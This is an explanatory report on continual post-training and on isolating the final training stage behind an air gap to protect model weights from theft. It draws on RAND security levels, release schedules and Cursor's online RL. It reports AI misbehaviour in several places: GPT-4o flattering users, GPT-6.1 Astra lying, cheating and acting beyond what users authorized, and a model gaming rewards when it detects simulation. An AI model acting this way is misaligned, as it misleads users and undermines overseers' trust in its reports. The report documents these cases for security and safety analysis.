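# Continual post-training and the isolation of the final training stage

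## Training stages and what isolating the last one requires

Continual post-training is the practice of repeatedly changing an AI model after its first release. The practice matters for computer security. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) hold files that a foreign intelligence service would want to copy. One idea for protecting those files is to run only the last part of a model's training on machines with no connection to any outside network. This is possible only if training has a last part with a beginning, an end and machines of its own, which depends on how developers make and update their models.

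### From text to a served model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its output depends on its weights, which are learned numbers, and a frontier model may have a trillion or more of them. Training is the search for good values for these weights.

Pretraining starts from random weights and an enormous body of text and code. For each token in the text, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next and computes a penalty, −log p. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to one and grows without limit as p falls toward zero. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Training on trillions of tokens takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips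 and produces the base model. This model already has most of the knowledge that the finished product will have, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

All training after pretraining is post-training. It usually has three parts, though developers repeat and mix them and the order varies.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on example conversations, written by people or by other models, using the same next-token penalty. The resulting model answers in the manner of the examples. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgment of which answer is better. In the classic version, developers first train a second model to predict those judgments, then adjust the main model's weights so that the second model scores its answers higher. The resulting model gives answers that people tend to prefer,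 and it declines some requests.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on tasks instead of examples. A task might be a math problem with a known answer, a bug with a set of tests, or an errand on a simulated computer. The model attempts each task many times, and each recorded and scored attempt is called a rollout. The training program then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. This changes the weights, so earlier rollouts came from a slightly different model. RL works best on fresh rollouts from the current version, which researchers call on-policy data, so an RL run has to generate rollouts in bulk while it trains the model.

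Throughout training, the training program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Developers keep them to restart after a hardware failure and to compare versions. Each checkpoint contains every weight, so a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, or half a terabyte if each weight is rounded to four bits.

Eventually the developer picks a checkpoint and puts it through a release gate, the tests and approvals it must pass before users get it. The developer then copies it to the machines that answer users. Running the model for them is called serving, or inference. Serving uses the weights and a prompt to produce a reply. It also produces deployment data, a record of prompts, outputs, tool results and user reactions. In the textbook picture, the weights stay fixed from deployment until a new model replaces them.

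### Why thieves would want the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the earlier development without paying for it. This is the main reason RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organization, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to them. The report cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the function that uses the weights, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The only other cost is running the model, which the report estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

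Theft can also undo safety work. Much of what makes a model refuse to help with a weapon, for example, is in its weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that anyone who steals the weights could remove those safeguards and distribute the modified model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, ranked this risk above the loss of intellectual property.

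A file of several terabytes is easier to notice on its way out than an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. But size only helps the defender if something slows the copying down. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying even files that large is trivial for someone with unthrottled access.

### Air gaps and the five security levels

A system is air-gapped when it has no network connection to outside networks. People can still carry data across the gap by hand, so its protection depends on the rules about what they may carry. Even so, an air gap does not guarantee security. RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks in its list of attacks, and cites a study by the security firm ESET on fifteen years of state attempts to breach such networks.

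RAND drew up five security levels based on interviews with about thirty experts. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Main measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Best-effort encryption in ordinary cloud data centers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage on servers only, never laptops; logs of all sensitive use |
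| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central locations; staff work through interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Physically separate setups; hardware that caps the outward flow |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot put out the weights |

Only the top two levels matter here. At SL4, the weights are kept in protected setups, each of which may be a single machine or a whole data center. Hardware limits the total amount of data that can leave over network connections, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year.

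The first of RAND's two options for storing the weights at SL5 is a completely isolated network. Taking anything out of it, even paper, should be rare and require review and approval by several people, and no more than 50GB may leave per month in total. RAND expected developers to put the training environment inside this network, along with any research that needs direct access to the weights.

The second way relies on a hardware security module (HSM) for machine learning, which RAND had not seen anyone build. Existing HSMs are tamper-resistant boxes that guard cryptographic keys. The new kind would hold a whole model and be able to run and fine-tune it, but would have no way to output the weights. All serving would happen on these devices. If the initial training could not fit inside them, developers would do it on the isolated network, load the weights into an HSM there, and carry the HSM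 out. No other storage device could leave with weights on it.

In 2024 RAND thought no one could reach SL5. A year later Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching it, informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting established at SL3, and she described the estimate as informal. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a standard for the level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They argue that frontier AI needs data center security standards that fit its particular uses, take productivity into account and can be updated.

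The experts behind the 2024 levels disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity. That matters for partial isolation, because much of its appeal is that those measures slow down fewer people.

### Security advice that follows the stages

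Much practical guidance assumes that training happens in a set order. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a later guide, sorts its controls by phase, with "develop" followed by "deploy" and then "operate". The "develop" phase covers pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. For this phase, the guide advises developers to segment and isolate their training environments, but it does not distinguish early from late training.

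The guide lists all its controls for the weights themselves (encryption, restricted access, storage on secure servers) under "deploy", which RAND describes as the move from controlled development to real-world use. This makes sense if one department finishes the weights and another looks after them. But one of the "deploy" controls is to protect weights cryptographically during their generation, which happens in training. A reader who applied the controls strictly by phase would protect the weights less during training than after it.

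### The case for isolating only the last stage

No published plan appears to propose isolating only the last stage of training. Two plans come close, and both are mainly about maintaining an existing model.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND report, wants the US government to start with small pilot facilities "that support inference but not pretraining". The pilots would test the technology and provide emergency protection for models that turn out to be critical only after training. He leaves open whether post-training could happen inside one. The other plan, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is a design for SL5 sites that protect trained models. RAND thinks these sites could be built today with proven technology, but they would need limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software. Fixed software would probably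 be workable for a site that serves models, but it would not work for a training team that rewrites its code every week.

Isolating the final stage is best understood as a partial form of the SL5 isolation in the 2024 report. The developer pretrains on ordinary, well-defended clusters, carries the base model across an air gap, finishes training on the isolated side, and brings out the final checkpoint.

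The obvious argument for isolating only the final stage is that isolating all of training would be expensive and hard to staff. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and pretraining needs very large clusters. Thiergart doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center, and thought that government-style compartmentalization would slow the companies down prohibitively. Under a partial plan, only one team would have to relocate and work under these restrictions, for part of the year.

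The other argument is that a late checkpoint is more valuable, because it contains everything the base model contains plus all of post-training, and it is ready to use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that developers should in principle protect every stage, but it names "the model weights post-training" as an attacker's most likely immediate target. The phrase could mean the weights that post-training produces or the weights once all training is over, but either way it refers to late checkpoints.

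The plan's weakness is that the base model stays outside the isolated environment. Whoever steals it has the whole product of pretraining and only has to redo the later training, which a state capable enough to justify SL5 defenses can probably do at least passably. The plan then delays the thief and somewhat lowers the quality of the resulting model, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't keep the thief from getting a strong model. The length of the delay depends on how well the developer keeps its post-training methods secret, and guarding weights doesn't protect those methods. RAND has had to write a separate set of security levels for algorithmic insights, with 44 ways of attacking them. Thiergart considers such secrets even harder to protect than weights, since they can be as short as a couple of lines of code.

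The 2024 report also sets a stricter standard than the partial plan meets. At SL5, RAND calls for every copy of the weights to be kept in a protected environment at all times, and it warns that one less secure copy is enough for a successful theft. But it lets developers match their measures to each model's assessed risk, so a defender of the partial plan has to argue that the base model alone is less dangerous to lose. That may be true of some models but not others, and it gets harder to argue as base models improve.

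The more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the stronger the reason to isolate that stage. But more reinforcement learning also requires keeping more machines and staff behind the air gap for longer. If post-training grows to the size of pretraining, isolating only post-training saves much less than its supporters hope.

### Four conditions

Suppose a developer accepts those trade-offs. The plan still only works if four things are true of the last stage.

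1. **The stage has a start and an end.** Someone must be able to name the day when the base model goes behind the air gap and the day when work on the weights stops. Full SL5 isolation has no need of such dates, because it covers the weights at all times. The partial plan does, because its savings come from the time spent outside. If the stage never ends, the developer is paying for a permanent isolated site.

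2. **The developer can list the machines that hold the weights.** An air gap goes around particular machines, and a copy on any machine that is missing from the list defeats it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in a small number of physical locations during both training and deployment, so that outsiders could check how they are used. Ordinary practice has been looser: in 2025, according to Thiergart, weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. Post-training makes for a longer list than one might think, since the machines that generate rollouts need the weights as well as the machines that update them. It also involves many people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that training takes many teams, so that many individuals end up with access, and advises giving it only to those who need it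 and only for as long as they do.

3. **A finished checkpoint comes out.** The release gate needs a definite object to test and approve, and so do the people guarding the boundary. A one-terabyte checkpoint is twenty times what RAND would let out of an isolated network in a month. It can leave only under the exception made for weights, sealed in a device that won't give them up again. That is a reasonable amount of ceremony for a few releases a year. It becomes a serious burden if the weights have to go out every day.

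4. **Crossings of the boundary are few enough to inspect.** A cap on volume can't replace people who look at what is leaving. At 50GB a month, a thief who hid weights in approved traffic would need twenty months to get a one-terabyte model out. But RAND also points out that a copy rounded to four bits still works decently and that even a portion of a model might be dangerous, and it advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. That brings the theft down to two months. So the protection rests on reviewers, and reviewers can only read so much. Consider a reinforcement learning run of one million rollouts, each of which calls some outside service ten times. It would send ten million requests across the boundary, and no team of people could read them.

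## Repeated releases from the same base model

How often a developer returns to the last stage of training partly determines whether that stage has a start and an end. Developers repeat post-training far more often than they pretrain a new base model. Each round may result in a product with a new version number, or in changed weights under an existing name.

### How developers make a new version

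To make a new version, a developer can redo all of post-training from the base model or continue from a checkpoint that has already been through some of it, such as the currently deployed model. Starting from the base model takes more work, but the new version doesn't carry over the previous version's unwanted behaviors. Continuing from a later checkpoint keeps what the model learned in the last round, though training on new tasks can weaken old abilities. To teach a model about recent events, a developer can also train it to predict the next token in newer text, as in the original pretraining. This is called continued pretraining.

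The choice of starting weights matters for partial isolation, which assumes that the weights going behind the air gap are worth much less than the weights coming out. That may be true of a base model. But if the developer starts from last month's release while ordinary servers are running it, a thief can steal a finished model from those servers, and isolation protects only the improvement made since that release.

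Post-training then runs again with new examples, new tasks or new ways of scoring answers. Several teams usually have changes to offer. They try each one separately and then have to combine the ones that worked. They can put all the new data and scoring rules into a single run, or they can merge weights directly. If W is the starting checkpoint, and W₁ and W₂ are two models trained from it, the merged model is

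W + a(W₁ − W) + b(W₂ − W)

where testing determines the numbers a and b. The arithmetic is quick, but it works well only for models with a common starting point, and the two changes can still interfere with each other.

Distillation transfers abilities from a large model to a smaller, cheaper one. The developer has the large model (the teacher) answer many prompts, then trains the small one (the student) to give the same answers. In a stricter version, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. If the teacher gives a token probability q and the student gives it p, the penalty is −Σ q log p over all possible tokens. When the teacher gives one token probability 1, this reduces to the pretraining penalty, −log p for that token. The student has fewer weights than the teacher, so it normally has its own base model.

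Distillation requires sending only the teacher's answers to the student. RAND's limit of 50GB a month for an isolated network would let out about ten billion tokens of text, at five bytes each, which is plenty for distillation. A developer could therefore keep a teacher's weights isolated and still let much of its ability out through approved traffic. Outsiders can also try to distill a model by buying its answers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation for its November 2026 models.

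A developer can publish a snapshot, a frozen copy of the model that programmers can keep using after newer ones appear. In a consumer app, it can also replace the weights without changing the model's name. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a published account of the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI says it is "continually iterating on our models". It took its comparison scores for older models from recent snapshots, and warns that they may differ slightly from the scores it published before.

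### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of one update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update went badly. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training. Staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it for launch. OpenAI doesn't say whether it combined the changes in one training run or by merging weights.

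During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each response on whether it was correct and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The set of signals and their relative weights shaped the model's behavior.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory (what it retains about a user) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

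For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer ten points above a flattering one, and two changes each add six points to the flattering answer's score. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores four points higher, and reinforcement learning keeps favoring it. With both, the flattering answer scores two points higher and training pushes the model toward flattery, a problem that testing each change separately would not reveal.

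Tests of the combined model also missed the problem. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. No deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after weighing their impressions against the test results.

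The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives one reason why a new prompt wasn't enough. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in its weights.

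Parts of this process would be awkward at an isolated site. OpenAI put the candidate on serving machines for the A/B test before deciding to launch it, so the release gate could not have been entirely behind an air gap. OpenAI could roll back quickly only because it still had the old weights. A developer that wants to undo a release within a day has to keep and protect at least two versions that are ready to serve.

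OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It started adding sycophancy tests, planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It now promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

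OpenAI's tests have also moved closer to real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026, OpenAI tested it on conversations representative of recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking, with identifying details removed. If OpenAI ran these pre-release tests inside an isolated site, it would have to bring in recent conversation data regularly.

### OpenAI's releases since August 2025

The table lists OpenAI's main general-purpose releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, including one update that kept its old name. "About" marks a rounded gap.

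| Release | Date | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | about 95 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | about 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | about 75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | about 55 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22, 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29, 2026 | 7 |
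| GPT-6 Luna, updated | October 29, 2026 | 30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 | 19 |

The dates for the two Astra models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The Luna update is listed in *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of such documents. That list also includes GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but the table omits them because the list doesn't give the day for either.

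Until July 2026, OpenAI released a new version about every two months. From September 3 to November 17, the releases in the table are 19 days apart on average. Much of this speedup comes from counting several model lines together. Astra is for the hardest work, Sol for everyday work, and Luna for high-volume clerical tasks. Astra went 75 days between releases, no faster than the earlier pace.

Competition sets some of the pace of releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly paused other projects in December 2025 to speed up development after Google released Gemini 3 (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition*). GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out ninety minutes after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). Anthropic followed with Sonnet 5.5 and planned to release a new Haiku in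 the coming weeks, so it too maintains several lines at once. A developer in this position would notice every day that an isolation procedure added to a release. Spending a week reviewing a checkpoint and moving it out of isolation is tolerable when releases are 75 days apart, but not when they are seven days apart.

Old versions also stay in use. After GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI kept the GPT-5 models available for three months, according to Antena 3's *OpenAI lansează primul update pentru Chat GPT-5*. OpenAI had earlier brought back GPT-4o one day after launching GPT-5 because users objected. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* reports that when GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT's chat tab in October 2026, it became the "Latest" menu option, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained as a separate choice. Anyone who had left the menu on "Latest" got different weights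 without choosing them. Frequent releases therefore increase the number of finished checkpoints a developer must protect at the same time.

### Which releases share a base model

Version numbers don't reliably show whether two releases share a base model. For example, OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model. Pro uses more computing power on each answer by working in parallel. Because the two products share one set of weights, a thief would need only one copy to have both.

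The GPT-4o updates are the next best documented. OpenAI gave each update new post-training but kept the model's name. It also describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. This suggests that all five updates used the same base, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright.

GPT-6 Astra probably had a new base model. OpenAI credited "advances across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI also said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, but that total could include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

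It's harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra shares that base. A model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from, is a weak clue. APIYI (2026), a reseller of access to models, lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, while TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry, lists May 18 for the later model. The difference could come from a new base model, continued pretraining of the old one, or fresher post-training data, as in the GPT-4o update.

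Even less is certain about the cheaper lines, Sol and Luna. They are presumably smaller than Astra, and if so they would need their own base models, whether or not OpenAI distilled Astra into them. Price is poor evidence of size, though, since OpenAI attributed the halved prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to better caching and inference, according to Last Week in AI. Each name may also cover more than one set of weights, since OpenAI says the Sol and Luna models in ChatGPT's chat tab are tuned for everyday conversation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 6 to all ChatGPT users with ‘Intelligent UI’*.

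In December 2026, thezvi reported that OpenAI had released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time, which could help outsiders identify products that share a base model. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p, so a perplexity of eight means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. If OpenAI said which base model each product came from, outsiders could see directly which products share one.

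When several releases share a base model, a stolen copy of it stays useful for longer. This affects the case for partial isolation, which leaves the base model outside the air gap. If a developer builds a year's releases on one base, a thief who copies it in January can keep applying new post-training methods to it until December.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A run can also end without a release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the launch and gave no new date.

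Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports why OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra before launch, as explained by Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. She said the model had improved in some ways, including being less prone to avoiding tasks, but fell short at staying within what users had authorized and at telling them what it had done. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it behaved more deceptively than the previous version. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had listed deception among the problems that would block a launch, so the revised launch check appears to have worked as intended.

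OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further reinforcement learning. If so, the company lost one round of post-training but could start another without repeating pretraining. A security team would then have to protect the rejected checkpoint along with the base model, or delete it. A model that is too unreliable to sell may still be worth stealing, because a thief can try to train the bad behavior out of it.

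OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the cancellation. According to OpenAI, it did substantially better than GPT-6 Sol on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The two lines had the same version number, but each went through the gate separately.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after the cancellation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Fifty days is plausible for a new round of post-training on an existing base, but OpenAI may also have had another run already going. The gate again led to changes. OpenAI says in the system card, quoted by thezvi, that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models after finding that they resisted jailbreaks (prompts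 meant to get around safeguards) less well. An isolation plan should therefore assume that work continues past the first candidate if needed, until one passes or the developer gives up.

### How many runs are under way at once

Suppose a developer has k parallel lines of models, releases a new version of each line every T days, and spends D days post-training each version. It starts an average of k/T post-training runs per day, and each lasts D days, so an average of kD/T runs are in progress at any time.

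In a hypothetical case with one line, 90 days between releases and 30 days of post-training, a run is in progress a third of the time (30/90). With three lines, each with 40 days between releases and the same 30 days of post-training, 2.25 runs are in progress at once on average (3 × 30/40).

The schedule determines how far the number of simultaneous runs departs from the average. If all three lines start together, the site has three runs for thirty days and then none for ten. If the developer spaces them evenly, two or three are always under way. If each line keeps its own unrelated schedule, the chance of finding no run on a given day is (1 − 30/40)³, or about 1.6 percent, roughly six days a year.

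The two Astra releases in OpenAI's record give a T of 75 days. With three lines and a guess of 30 days for D, the average is 1.2 runs. The true average is probably higher, because the formula counts only runs that lead to a release. If a quarter of runs end without a release, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, the average in the second example rises from 2.25 to 3. Separate trial runs for each proposed change would raise it further.

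D may also grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. Once D exceeds T, the next version in each line has to start before the current one is finished, so it can't start from the current one's final checkpoint. The developer has to start from the base model or an intermediate checkpoint instead.

Even so, every run can have a boundary. It starts on the day staff load a particular checkpoint and ends on the day they stop changing the weights, either because a candidate has passed the gate or because they have abandoned it. Another run on nearby machines doesn't change those dates. If the runs share a pool of chips, the machines assigned to each may change daily, so it makes sense to air-gap the whole pool.

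Constant activity does remove the time savings. In the first example, the isolated site has no run for eight months of the year, so its staff can work elsewhere during that time. In the second, it needs permanent staff and enough capacity for three runs, though it can still be smaller than a site that also does pretraining. The dates are meaningful only if the weights stay fixed between runs, which they don't if a developer updates the served model every few hours.

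## Reinforcement learning on live users

In online reinforcement learning (online RL), a developer trains a model on its users' reactions, serves them the updated model, and repeats the process. The weights change every few hours while this continues, so the last stage of training has no clear end date. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, has published the fullest account of the practice. It first used online RL on Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and later on Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole programming tasks.

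### Tab and the decision to suggest

Tab runs each time a user types a character or moves the cursor. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. When the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays the predicted edit, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key.

Wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes nobody could predict what a programmer will do next, so the model should often suggest nothing. One solution is a separate filter, which GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used in 2022. The filter scored each suggestion using eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions.

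Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. If Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only when the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it, it can give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. When the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximizes reward will make no suggestion below that point. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

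Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. If traffic were even throughout the day, that would be 25 to 33 million requests per step. The model that became the default in September 2025 made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected.

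### Why the data has to come from the current model

Cursor changes Tab's weights with a policy gradient, a standard way to raise a model's average reward. Write s for the situation (the user's code and the position of the cursor), a for what the model does there, and π(a|s) for the probability that the model gives to doing it. If R(s, a) is the reward and J is the average reward, then

∇J = average of R(s, a) × ∇log π(a|s)

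The symbol ∇ stands for a list of numbers, one per weight, that show how fast a quantity rises as each weight rises. So ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that would make action a more likely. For each recorded suggestion, the training program computes this direction and multiplies it by the reward. The update is the average of these products, which shift the weights toward accepted suggestions and away from rejected ones.

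The average has to run over actions that the current model chose. To see why, take one spot in the code where the model shows a certain suggestion with probability q. The average reward there is q(p − 0.25), which changes by p − 0.25 per unit of q. The formula gets the same number from the records. A fraction q of them contain the suggestion, each of those earns p − 0.25 on average, and the derivative of log q is 1/q, so the result is

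q × (p − 0.25) × 1/q = p − 0.25

The two q's cancel only because the model being trained also produced the records. If the records come from last week's version, which showed the suggestion half the time, and the current version shows it a tenth of the time, the result is 0.5 × (p − 0.25) × 10, which is five times too large. Results for other places in the code will be off by different factors, so the combined update points in the wrong direction.

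The training program can correct for this by multiplying each record by the importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Here the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which cancels the error exactly.

But the correction works badly when the two versions differ a lot. If the old version showed a suggestion 1 percent of the time and the current one shows it half the time, each such record gets fifty times the weight, and a few users can determine the update. In longer outputs, the ratios for each token multiply. If the current model is 1 percent more likely to choose each token of a thousand-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000.

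Developers often cap the ratio, which stops a few records from dominating the update but makes it slightly wrong. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a similar problem in estimating how much two versions of a model differ. One estimator uses the same kind of ratio and becomes extremely noisy when the versions differ a lot, so Cursor chose another.

Fresh data avoids the problem, but developers can get fresh reactions from users only by serving them the new weights, so online RL ties training to serving. A developer could carry a month of user records into an isolated site, but those records would be on-policy only for the first update. Every later update would depend on corrections that get less reliable as the model moves away from the version users saw.

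### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor announced that it was using a similar method on Composer, under the name "real-time RL". Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model's work. One cycle collects billions of tokens.
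3. Cursor's data systems turn those responses into rewards.
4. The training program calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights, and adjusts them.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations to check for significant regressions. These include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle starts.

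Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments, but it also trains on live users because users are hard to simulate. A simulated computer can be close to a real one, but a simulated user makes requests and judgments that a real user wouldn't. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes the difference between training and use.

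However, live users provide a much weaker training signal than simulation does. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts. A user sends a request once and sees one answer. If the user is happy, the model may have done well, or the task may have been easy, and only averaging over many users can distinguish the two.

That average takes a lot of data. Suppose users accept one style of answer 51 percent of the time and another 50 percent. With n reactions to each style, the typical error in the measured difference is about 0.71/√n. The true difference doesn't reach twice that error until n is 20,000, and a difference half as large would need 80,000. A training update has to pick out many such small differences at once.

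Jackson and colleagues report that the objective is noisy even with on-policy data and that the model needs large batches to make progress. Cursor can't split a large batch into many small updates, because the first update would make the rest of the batch out of date. It therefore takes very large steps on fully on-policy data, according to Cassano, and its GPUs sit idle for long periods between steps.

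A cycle lasts as long as it takes to collect a batch, wait for users' reactions, and update, test and deploy the model. Collection is faster with more users, but reactions take longer to arrive when tasks are longer. At the time of the announcement, users usually gave feedback within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before returning to the user. Cassano said his team was shortening the cycle to make training more stable, and would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer.

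Live training also can't produce a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback. Cursor first teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, called the live stage the "cherry on top". That suggests a developer who wanted a definite end to training could drop the live stage and lose relatively little, at least for now.

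A developer who kept to a five-hour training cycle would have trouble maintaining an air gap. That schedule allows almost five checkpoints a day, or 144 in a thirty-day month, and staff would have to carry each one out in a sealed device, day and night.

The release gate also has to fit into the cycle. An automated evaluation can catch a drop in coding scores within an hour or two, but it might well miss a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. A week-long A/B test would span 33 cycles.

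### What the A/B test measured

Cursor's published results for live training on Composer come from version 1.5, which it released in February 2026. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor reports using more computing power for post-training than was used to pretrain the base model. A plan that isolated all of Composer 1.5's post-training would therefore have covered more than half of the computation used to train the model.

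In the A/B test, Cursor measured three changes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, and users would probably notice a 10 percent cut in waiting time. But Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error, so outsiders can't tell how much of the first two changes is noise. It also doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10 percent of users sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative drop of 3.13 percent would bring that to 9.7 percent, while a drop of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.9 percent.

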